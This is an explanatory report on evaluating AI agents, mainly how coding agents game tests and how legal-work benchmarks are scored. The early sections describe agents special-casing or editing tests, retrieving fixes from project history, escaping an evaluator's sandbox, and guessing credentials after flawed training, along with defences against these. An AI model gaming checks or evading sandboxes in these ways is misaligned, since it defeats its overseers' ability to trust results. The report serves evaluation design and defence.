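These LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by gaming the tests. Agents therefore probably game them much more often than they would on ordinary work. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, agents gamed the tests more often when the original task was easy.

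### Rates on newer models

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models the impossible LiveCodeBench problems in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off problems, the stronger Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed a conflicting problem. Every gamed pass came from special-casing. In 16 of the study's 55 gamed runs, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests, so gaming isn't always a last resort.

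AI laboratories run similar tests. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard or impossible cybersecurity problems and planted a second copy of the answer outside the assigned target. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted copy in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted services. Astra's written reasoning also often included the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible, so the model may behave differently when a task doesn't look like a test.

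How often agents game the check depends heavily on the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, they range from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between the two Opus models is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports gaming in most runs on one set of tasks and in none on a set of competition mathematics problems. A designer can therefore reduce gaming a lot by changing the task, without changing the model.

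### Hidden tests and read-only tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming fell to almost zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that wrote unusually general code to handle unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also removed useful feedback and lowered success on the original, solvable tasks.

As a compromise, the agent can be given read-only tests, which it can read and run but not change, and the harness restores the originals before scoring. In the same experiment, read-only tests brought back the honest successes that were lost when the tests were hidden. They worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed mostly by editing tests, but they don't stop an agent from special-casing the tests. They would have made little difference to the gamed runs in Ghosh's study, since none of those runs ended with an edited test.

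Allowing more attempts involves a similar trade-off. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests failed raised honest success from 80% to 83%, averaged over the models, and gaming of the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. If nearly all the tasks are solvable, the three-point gain in honest success may well outweigh the five-point rise in gaming.

A designer can keep some of the feedback by showing the agent one set of tests and scoring it on another. *SpecBench*'s visible tests check each feature separately, and its hidden tests combine those features as a user would. For the calendar app, a visible test might check that "2h" gives 120, and a hidden one might book a three-hour meeting and look for clashes. Code with a special case for "2h" would pass the visible test but fail the hidden one. Somebody has to write the extra tests and keep them private, and the designer can't tell from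 a failure alone whether the agent gamed the visible tests or made an honest mistake.

A model that reads the agent's work can help detect gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that such a judge was highly effective in clear cases and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little. Judges do worse on larger projects. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86 to 89% of gamed passes on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where an agent could present its special-case code as support for older software.

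Asking the agent may also reveal that it gamed the check. While working, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not mention the special case in any of their 52 gamed runs. When Ghosh asked for a final report, they disclosed it every time.

### No project history and no network

Tasks built from past repairs have a further weakness, because the real fix may be in the version history that comes with the code or on the public web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding editor and its own model, Composer 2.5. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor then withheld the version history until scoring and blocked network access except to sites that supply software packages.

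| Model | Score with normal access | Score with history and network sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The audit implies that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when the environment was sealed, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of that drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

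Luo and colleagues at Scale AI found that gaming on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro changed greatly between model generations. They compared each company's models on tasks that the models had passed, and counted a task as gamed if any passing attempt involved confirmed gaming.

| Model | Passed tasks with confirmed gaming |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% of 49 |
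| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% of 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% of 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% of 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% of 96 |

A model that stops gaming a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from its count. This explains little of Claude's improvement, since Fable 5 gamed 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But the researchers did not give every model the same access to history and the web, so the newest models may have had fewer chances to game the tasks.

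Blocking one way to get the answer may leave another open. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the fix in the project's history, and repeating the original agent's command no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, however, an agent found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. A designer should therefore run fresh agents after each repair as well as retry the known shortcut. The isolation can still fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in an external evaluator's sandbox to read files outside it.

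Isolation also makes tasks harder and less realistic. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, three models copied a published description of a robot instead of reconstructing it. With the network blocked, only one of nine new attempts passed. Jain adds that the skill a designer wants to measure can include using the history and the web, and removing them would then spoil the test.

### Grading in a separate container

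An agent that can change the environment where its tests run may be able to change the result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) identifies this weakness in SWE-bench, whose scoring program accepted test results from a container that the agent's patch could change. Terminal-Bench's separate grading container, which receives only the agent's output files, removes this weakness. It requires extra engineering, because the harness must copy everything the checks need and rebuild anything that has to be running.

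A copied answer or a special case can still pass when grading happens in a separate, clean container. Revelo, which sells evaluations in this format, therefore overstates the protection when it writes that separate grading "shuts the door on reward hacking". Luo and colleagues describe a task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and adjusted an invented calculation until its output matched them, which moving the grader would not have prevented.

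Designers can look for shortcuts in a task before using it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of terminal work and found that current models could game 323 of them (16%) from the task description alone. Their repair method uses three agents. One tries to pass without doing the work, another changes the verifier to reject each shortcut the first one finds, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, every task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 goes through a loop like this before it counts.

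### Letting the agent report an impossible task

An agent with no way to report a faulty task can only fail or game the test. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini) let agents stop a run by submitting a set phrase if they found an error in the task. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Success on the solvable tasks fell slightly. People also have to read the reports, because an agent could use the phrase to abandon a task that is hard but solvable.

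Clearer instructions cost even less. With the loosest instructions in the ImpossibleBench experiments, GPT-5 and o3 gamed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. Telling them to stop at a faulty test, and not to shape the code around it, lowered this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions on 60 one-off problems:

| Added sentence | Problems gamed |
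|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Success on the solvable versions did not change. Other tests show much weaker effects. A warning lowered the average rate in *BAITBENCH* by only six points. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, Opus 4.6 gamed more with a warning (31.6%) than without one (24.0%). Instructions are worth adding, but they can't replace barriers.

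### When the verifier also trains the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the score comes from a verifier, such as a test suite or a legal rubric, training also rewards any attempt the verifier accepts by mistake. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly in two of 100 attempts and passes the tests by cheating in six. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts then reinforce cheating, and if the task can't be solved honestly, all of them do.

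*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased gaming. The effect varies across models. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models were very slow to learn to game coding problems unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for shortcuts. After training on examples of gaming, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalized the gaming to new problems much more readily.

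While training Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic found a small set of faulty tasks. They presented a login screen but did not supply the right credentials, so training rewarded guessing passwords. Anthropic then tested its models in computer environments without this fault. Every model tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to get around the environment's limits in about 20% of its runs. Since the other models guessed too, the faulty tasks in Mythos 5.1's training may not be the only cause. Anthropic removed those tasks from later training runs. Across all its training tasks, Mythos 5.1 had successfully gamed its tasks at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, so a low average did not rule out a problem in one kind of work.

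## Giving an agent legal work that can be scored

A legal memo can't be tested by running it, as code can, so a designer who wants to score one has to decide beforehand what it must contain. Harvey, which sells legal AI, did this for its Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026 and covering 24 areas of law. Harvey gains if law firms come to trust agents with this kind of work, and it recently reached a valuation of $11 billion, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). It has published the benchmark's code and part of the dataset, and it keeps 120 tasks private for scoring.

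### Building one task

Harvey started from client matters that practicing lawyers had handled and split them into jobs that a partner might give to an associate, a more junior lawyer. One task involves the fictional sale of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Contracts often contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party new rights, such as the right to cancel, when a company gets a new owner. The buyer's lawyers need to find these clauses before the deal closes.

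As Grupen and colleagues describe it, the task has four parts:

1. An instruction from the partner asks for a review of the contracts and a report to the team handling the deal. The wording appears in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), a post by a company that tests AI models. It is 24 words long and does not say which contracts contain a problem.

2. The closed matter file holds eight important contracts among other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred pay plan, that may or may not matter.

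3. The deliverable is a Word document called `coc-analysis-report.docx`. It must include a summary, an analysis of each contract, a severity rating for each risk and advice on what to do about it.

4. A rubric lists 57 criteria, each of which the document either meets or fails. They cover nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the file, with four to nine criteria per issue.

One criterion is that the report must say the Pinnacle license, which is in the file, stops being exclusive after a change of control. Other criteria for the same issue might cover how serious the loss is, how much money is at stake and what the buyer should ask for. A few criteria span several contracts. For instance, the report must add up the total financial exposure and address the contracts' different definitions of "change of control".

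Planting the issues gives the designer a known answer. Nobody can be sure how many problems a real set of contracts contains, so nobody can be certain that a report found them all. The drawback is that an agent gets no credit for a sound point that no criterion covers. The instruction does not list the criteria, so they work like the hidden tests of a coding task. For example, an agent has to work out for itself that a deal team would want a timeline of the consents it needs.

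### Six tools and three skills

The agent works with these files much as a coding agent works with a project. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a test of 33 models on the private tasks, the agent has six tools, which let it read, edit and write files, search for file names, search for text inside files, and run shell commands. It also has three skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for handling Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It has no internet access.

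The shell and the file reader made up 92% of the tool calls. Text search accounted for only 0.3%, because it works poorly on Word and Excel formats and the skills rely on shell commands. A designer could probably remove the two search tools without much harm, but only a rerun without them would confirm this. Artificial Analysis went further in its own version of the benchmark and gave agents a simple tool for running code instead of Harvey's tools and skills.

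LegalAgentBench, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, by contrast gives agents 37 tools, many of which look up one kind of record, such as a company or a court, in a fixed collection of databases. These lookups suit questions whose answers are in a database, but they would help little with the Crestview report, where the agent has to read contracts whose contents nobody has sorted into fields.

### Checking and revising the draft

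Harvey also examined how agents worked. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) sorts the agents' actions into patterns and compares task completion rates with and without each pattern. A task counted as complete only if the agent met every criterion.

| What the agent did | Difference in tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Revised the draft after checking it | +1.5 points |
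| Checked the draft | +0.8 points |
| Covered more than 90% of the documents before drafting | +0.4 points |
| Made five or more tool calls at once | −0.5 points |
| Drafted without checking or revising later | −1.2 points |

A gain of 1.5 points is large when the best model completed only 7.1% of tasks. But these are correlations. Claude Opus 4.7 revised its own work more visibly than the other models and also had the highest score, so the pattern may partly reflect that a stronger model happens to revise more. Some tasks may also leave more room for revision than others. Running the same model on the same tasks, with and without an instruction to revise, would show whether revising causes the improvement.

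A student project at Stanford University came closer to such an experiment, because it changed the harness and kept the model fixed. The students' harness leads the model through legal work in a set order. It identifies the kind of document the partner wants, ties each point to a source in the file, has the model fill in structured notes before drafting, and then checks and repairs the result. The students tested it on 188 of the public tasks that they had not used to build it.

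| Model | Criteria met with Harvey's harness | Criteria met with the structured harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.3% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 75.6% |

The structured harness helped the small model a lot, but the model still did not complete any tasks. The same harness made the large model perform worse. The students had refined it over about 200 rounds with the small model, so it may contain steps that only a weak model needs. Because they changed every part of the harness at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from checking and repair.

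### Four sets of results

The best published score on the private tasks rose from 7.1% in May to 27.1% at the end of October. Much of that rise may come from changes in the test. By December, Artificial Analysis had also replaced its first version with a stricter one, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

| Date in 2026 | Tester | Best model | Tasks completed | Criteria met | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
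| May | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not given | Judges from several model families, averaged |
| July | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% | One judge |
| October | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% | Two judges, averaged |
| December | Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | Three judges, with a penalty for false statements |

These figures do not form a trend, because the harness, the judges and the tasks all changed. In July, Artificial Analysis gave no credit for a report saved under the wrong file name, while Harvey's version accepted near matches. Vals AI used Harvey's harness but improved it. For example, the harness now shortens a model's prompt when it gets too long, which previously would have made the run fail. Before the October test, Harvey had also removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet. Vals AI also fixed a fault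 in how the judges read Word files. Some tasks ask the agent to mark changes to a contract, and the judges previously could not see which words the agent had inserted or deleted.

Grading rules can change which model looks better. In Vals AI's test, Grok 4.7 completed 18.3% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra 7.1%. In the December version from Artificial Analysis, the two nearly tied, at 9.4% and 8.6%. That version gives no credit for a task if the report contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader about something substantive. Grok averaged 0.74 of these per task and Astra 0.03, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

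The harness also has a large effect. Harvey measured it on a separate set of corporate law tasks from the company Mercor, whose setup gives agents access to files through MCP tools. Switching to Harvey's setup, which gives agents a shell, raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2. Readers can therefore compare models within one row's test, but not across rows.

Prices vary even more than scores. In Vals AI's test, a run of GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $25.46, while MiMo V2.6 Flash cost 9 cents and completed almost twice as many tasks. At that price, a firm would spend about 70 cents on seven or eight reports to get one complete report on average, and a lawyer would have to find out which one was complete.

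### From 96% of criteria to 27% of tasks

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but failed almost three quarters of the tasks. This can happen when rubrics are long, because the formula for long tasks, *p*ⁿ, applies to criteria as well as steps. The public tasks average about 60 criteria, and the private ones should be similar.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed if misses were independent | Tasks actually completed |
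|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 4% | 17.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 2% | 12.9% |

All three models did much better than the formula predicts, so their misses must cluster in some of the tasks. Argon met 96.3% of the criteria, missing about 2.2 per task on average. Since it missed none in 27% of the tasks, it missed an average of about three in the others.

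Harvey's rubric design makes failed criteria likely to cluster. An agent that overlooks the Pinnacle license fails every criterion for that issue and probably gets the total exposure wrong as well. Some tasks are also harder than others.

Differences in rubric length would have a similar effect. Suppose half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, which still averages 60. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would complete 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or about 25% overall, even if every miss were independent. The overall rates therefore aren't enough to tell how much of the clustering comes from related criteria. The kind of task may matter, though the evidence is weak because there were only five private tasks in each area. Averaged over all the models, agents met the largest share of criteria in corporate mergers but completed the largest share of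 tasks in energy law.

By the same formula, an agent facing 60 independent criteria per task would have to meet 98.9% of them on average to complete half its tasks, and 99.8% to complete nine in ten. Clustering lowers those figures somewhat, but small improvements near the top still greatly increase the number of tasks completed. Argon met just under three more criteria in every hundred than Kimi K3 and completed twice as many tasks.

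### Whether one omission should fail a report

Harvey counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every criterion, which it calls all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because the missing ones could change the price of the deal or surface after it closes. An omission is also hard to notice. If the Crestview report leaves out one contract, the partner can discover this only by checking the contracts, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, another legal test, uses all-pass grading because a partly correct answer may read as sound, which can make it more dangerous than a wrong one.

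This argument is about missing risks, but Harvey's criteria also cover matters such as formatting. A report that finds all nine issues but formats a heading wrongly fails, just like one that misses the Pinnacle license. A rule that requires the report to deal properly with all nine issues, and gives partial credit for the other criteria, would fit Harvey's reasoning better. FrontierCode makes a similar separation between essential and other criteria for code.

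Partners also expect to revise an associate's draft. A draft that misses one of 57 criteria may still save most of the work for a firm that reviews every report anyway. METR's reviewers found something similar with patches that passed the tests but still needed work.

All-pass grading is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly failed one criterion in a hundred, a perfect report graded on 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. All-pass grading also doesn't distinguish between the weakest agents. In Artificial Analysis' July test, 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. The Stanford students' harness improved their small model by 29 points, but its all-pass score was zero both before and after.

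A report can meet nearly all the criteria and still contain false statements, such as a description of a contract clause that does not exist, because most criteria cover only what the report should contain. In the December test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than the leading model did, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. All-pass grading has the same weakness unless the tester adds a separate check for false statements, as Artificial Analysis did.

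All-pass grading with such a check is the right standard for work that goes to a client without review, and no agent comes close to meeting it. For drafts that a lawyer will revise, it is more useful to know how many criteria each report missed, and which ones. Artificial Analysis now also publishes the share of reports that missed at most one or two criteria and contained no material hallucination.

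### Short questions and long assignments

A designer can make legal work much easier to score by asking for short, narrow tasks. LegalBench consists of 162 kinds of short task. In one, the model classifies a trademark, and the answer might be "fanciful", meaning that the name is an invented word. A program compares the model's answer with the expected one. Harvey found that even this simple check can reject a correct answer, such as "the mark is fanciful", because the program accepts only the single word.

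The questions in Vals AI's Legal Research Bench are broader. In one, a trucking company has leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The cooling units break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before repairing them. The agent has to work out whether the trucking company can stop paying. It can search court decisions and the web for up to three hours, and its answer has to contain every item on a rubric that lawyers wrote. The rubrics average 9.35 items.

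Vals AI ran several models on Harvey's benchmark and on both of these.

| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench | Harvey's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3% | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.4% | 47.1% | 18.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2% | 46.2% | 12.9% |

Vals AI's *LegalBench* reports that the best score of any model on LegalBench was 88.6%. On Legal Research Bench, the other shorter test, the best score was 55.8%.

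Scores fall steeply as the assignments get broader, but the three tests use different scoring. LegalBench gives a point for each correct answer, while the other two use all-pass grading with rubrics of very different lengths. The difference in rubric length alone could explain the drop between the last two columns. Argon would need to meet roughly 94% of items to complete 54.8% of tasks with about nine independent items each, and it met 96.3% of the criteria on Harvey's benchmark. The longer assignments may be harder mainly because there are more things to get right, rather than because each item takes more legal skill.

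Breadth also seems to matter within Legal Research Bench, where the scoring method stays the same. Some questions require the agent to combine several authorities, such as courts that disagree or states with different rules. Across all models, agents completed 20.7% of these questions, compared with 28.4% of all questions. Every model did worse on these questions than on the rest.

With a large enough file, each criterion does get harder to meet. Harvey has a separate set of tasks in which the agent has to find the risks in up to 80 million tokens of documents, far more than a model can read at once. No standard agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey then tried a harness in which a lead agent searches the documents with code and delegates parts of the review to other agents, each with its own prompt. With GLM-5.2 as the lead agent, this harness met 46.1%. After GLM-5.2 was trained,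 that rose to 60.1%, largely because the model learned to delegate more of the reading.

LegalBench, the narrowest of the three tests, is the least informative about current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 87.4% on it, less than a point below Argon. On Legal Research Bench, Gemini scored 20.7%, 34 points below Argon.

### Training a model on legal rubrics

Later in 2026, Harvey trained a model called Tenet through reinforcement learning, using legal rubrics as the reward. Tenet is based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey had until then relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Harvey therefore now has its own model to promote on the benchmark it wrote.

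Tenet trained on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as the Crestview report and an average of 50 criteria each. For each task, the model made eight attempts, and another model judged them against the rubric. The reward consisted mainly of the share of criteria the attempt met, the number of legal issues it resolved, and a bonus for meeting every criterion. A small adjustment favored shorter documents.

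So Harvey gives partial credit in training, although it gives none in its published scores. This is probably because, when nearly every attempt at a task fails, all-pass grading gives the failed attempts the same score of zero, and training can't use those scores to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many of the private tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. That implies a completion rate of about 10% before training and just under 20% after. Fireworks AI, Harvey's partner in the training, reports in *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* that the cost per task rose only slightly, from $5.62 for Kimi K3 to $5.92 for Tenet.

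Some of the nine points may have come from differences in testing rather than from training. Harvey took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI but ran the Tenet tests itself, in a harness with an extra tool for marking the work as finished. The judges may also have worked differently in the two sets of runs. Testing both models in the same harness with the same judges would show how much of the difference came from training.

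A model trained on rubrics might also learn what Harvey's rubrics tend to reward without getting better at legal work. Harvey responds that Tenet improved on tests it had not seen in training. One of these was Mercor's set of corporate law tasks, but Harvey ran Tenet in Harvey's own harness and compared its score with the one Mercor had published for Kimi K3. That harness alone had raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so part of Tenet's lead did not come from training. A contract negotiation test from the company Crosby is better evidence, because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness and judging.

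The Stanford students also trained their small model, hoping it would no longer need the structured harness. After they trained it to copy successful runs from that harness, it met 39.9% of the criteria in the ordinary harness, about the same as before. Reinforcement learning with the rubrics raised this to 67.5%, nearly what the untrained model had scored in the structured harness. But the students used the same judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to reward the model during training and to score it afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge accepts.

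## Checking legal work by machine, by model and by lawyer

In Harvey's benchmark, a model scores every criterion, including some that need no judgement. A program could confirm that the Crestview report has the right file name and that its total exposure equals the sum of the amounts it lists, but not whether losing the exclusive Pinnacle license deserves a "high" severity rating. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) found that legal tasks vary greatly in how easy it is to identify a correct answer, and that the tasks that would change the profession most are harder to evaluate. A designer can save money and gain certainty by giving each requirement to the simplest checker that can settle it, and using models and lawyers only where a program can't.

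### What a program can check

| Requirement | How a program can check it | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case exists | Look up the citation in a database of court decisions | A real case that does not support the point |
| The quotation is accurate | Search the decision for the same words | Words from a dissenting judge, presented as the court's ruling |
| The case is still good law | Look it up in a citator, a service that records how later decisions treated it | A later decision that undermines the case without mentioning it |
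| Defined terms and cross-references work | Confirm that each term has a definition and each clause number exists | A reference to the wrong clause |
| Every edit to a contract is marked | Reject all the tracked changes and compare the result with the original | A properly marked edit that hurts the client |
| The filing has the right format | Count the pages and check the font and margins | A confusing argument |
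| Dates and sums are right | Recalculate them | A deadline counted from the wrong event, or a contract left out of the total |

These checks can also reject correct work. A search for an exact quotation fails if the lawyer shortened the passage with an ellipsis, which is normal practice. A citation lookup can flag a real decision if its database doesn't include it. A lawyer can correct either mistake in a minute or two by opening the decision, whereas an error that the checks miss can reach a judge.

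Citators require more human work than the other lookups because someone has to decide whether a later court rejected a case or merely distinguished it. Commercial publishers sell them as part of research subscriptions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free one that the nonprofit Free Law Project is building. Free Law Project is testing it on examples of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

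### Invented cases and misused real ones

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected 2,334 cases involving such material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate count of British cases, including suspected ones, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

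The problem seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline to better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered. The latest counts may rise as more decisions are found, and the database can include only fabrications that somebody noticed. In June, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) described such filings as growing steadily, but the decline was barely visible then.

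A citation lookup works well for catching invented cases. Free Law Project's public tool checks one citation at a time, and its developer version checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* found that lawyers, clerks and judges still do most of this checking by hand. A harness could run the lookup automatically and block a brief's release until every citation matches a real case.

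That barrier would not stop an agent from misusing a real case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one example, *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and false accounts of the law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. An automatic quotation check would have rejected the original brief but passed the corrected one, which had no quotations left to compare.

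A checker has to read the case to catch this. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can do so. It corrupted real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, either by replacing the case with another or by keeping the case and changing the page cited to support the statement.

| Corrupted citation | Share that models caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong case | 93 to 100% |
| Right case, wrong page, in court opinions | 37 to 61% |
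| Right case, wrong page, in briefs | 52 to 83% |

The ranges cover 14 model configurations. Models that missed a wrong page accepted it because it dealt with the right topic. Real misuse probably resembles the wrong pages more than the wrong cases, since a lawyer or an agent would rarely cite a case on an unrelated subject. If a brief misused five cases and a model had a 60% chance of catching each one, it would catch all five only 8% of the time. A model is therefore useful for finding citations that a lawyer should reread, but passing its check is weak evidence that the other citations are sound.

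Some harmful errors involve no false statement. Hicks cites Harvey's tests of AI-written briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The models also relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator could catch that error, but spotting a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the case.

### Rules written as code

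A compiler can check a program because the programming language has exact rules. Some statutes are nearly as exact. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home leave up to $250,000 of the gain out of their income, or up to $500,000 for many married couples who file jointly. They generally must have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

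Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for statutes, in 2021, and used this section as an example. A programmer works through the statute with a lawyer and writes the code for each paragraph beside its text. Statutes often state a general rule first and give the exceptions much later, and Catala lets the code follow the same order. To find the limit for a particular seller, the program works as follows:

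1. It looks for exceptions whose conditions are met.
2. If one applies, it uses that exception's result. For a qualifying couple, this is $500,000.
3. If none applies, it uses the general rule, which gives $250,000.
4. If two apply and neither has priority over the other, it stops and reports a conflict.

A conflict can reveal a contradiction in the statute or a mistake in the translation. When Catala's designers translated the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official program. But code that required three years of residence instead of two would still compile. A lawyer has to catch that mistake by comparing the code with the statute, just as a mathematician has to check that a formal theorem matches the intended one.

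A program that can calculate the right answer can also help to score an agent. TaxCalcBench, which the tax software company Column Tax released in 2025, gives a model the details of 51 fairly simple US tax returns. The model completes each return, and the harness compares it with the correct one line by line. A strict score requires every line to match, while a lenient one allows a difference of $5 per line. The allowance matters because the official tax table groups similar incomes together, so a model that uses a percentage formula instead can be a few dollars off.

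The best models in 2025 completed fewer than a third of the tax returns correctly. They misused the tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged who was eligible for particular benefits. Current models would probably do much better, but a designer has little reason to rely on a model's arithmetic here, because the agent can collect the facts and pass them to a tax program. The main risk is then that the agent supplies a wrong fact, such as the wrong filing status, which makes the result wrong even if the program calculates correctly.

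Section 121 also shows a limit of this approach. People who sell too early can still exclude part of the gain if the main reason for the sale was "unforeseen circumstances". Tax regulations list some events that qualify, such as a divorce or the birth of twins, and a program can check for those. Whether any other event qualifies depends on the facts of the case. Catala can treat "unforeseen" as a yes-or-no input, but a person has to supply the answer.

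Legal scholars call such terms open-textured, and "reasonable" is the most common example. If a contract gives a supplier a reasonable time to repair a machine, a court might consider how badly the customer needs the machine, whether parts are available and what the supplier promised. The next case may involve a fact that nobody had thought of. A programmer could define a reasonable time as 14 days, and the program would then give consistent answers, but it would be applying a term the parties had not agreed to.

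### Two judges for every report

Models can apply criteria that a program can't, and they do it quickly enough for large tests. Vals AI's results for Harvey's benchmark now cover 44 models. With 120 tasks and about 60 criteria per task, each judge has to decide more than 300,000 times whether a report meets a criterion. RAND, a US research organization, found in a study of automatic grading that a model with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. But the human graders were not experts, so the result does not show that a model can replace a lawyer.

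Vals AI uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averages their pass rates. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.1% corresponds to 65 passes in 240 verdicts, two for each of 120 tasks. Since 65 is odd, the judges must have disagreed about at least one report. At most 32 reports (26.7%) can have passed both judges, but the average doesn't show whether the actual number was close to that or far lower. Publishing the share of reports that passed both judges would settle this.

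Before version 1.1, Vals AI counted a criterion as met only if both judges agreed that it was. It now averages the judges' pass rates, as Harvey does, which gives a higher figure for the same verdicts. The difference between the two figures is half the rate at which the judges disagree. Argon met 96.3% of the criteria under the new rule, so the judges can have disagreed about at most 7.4% of them.

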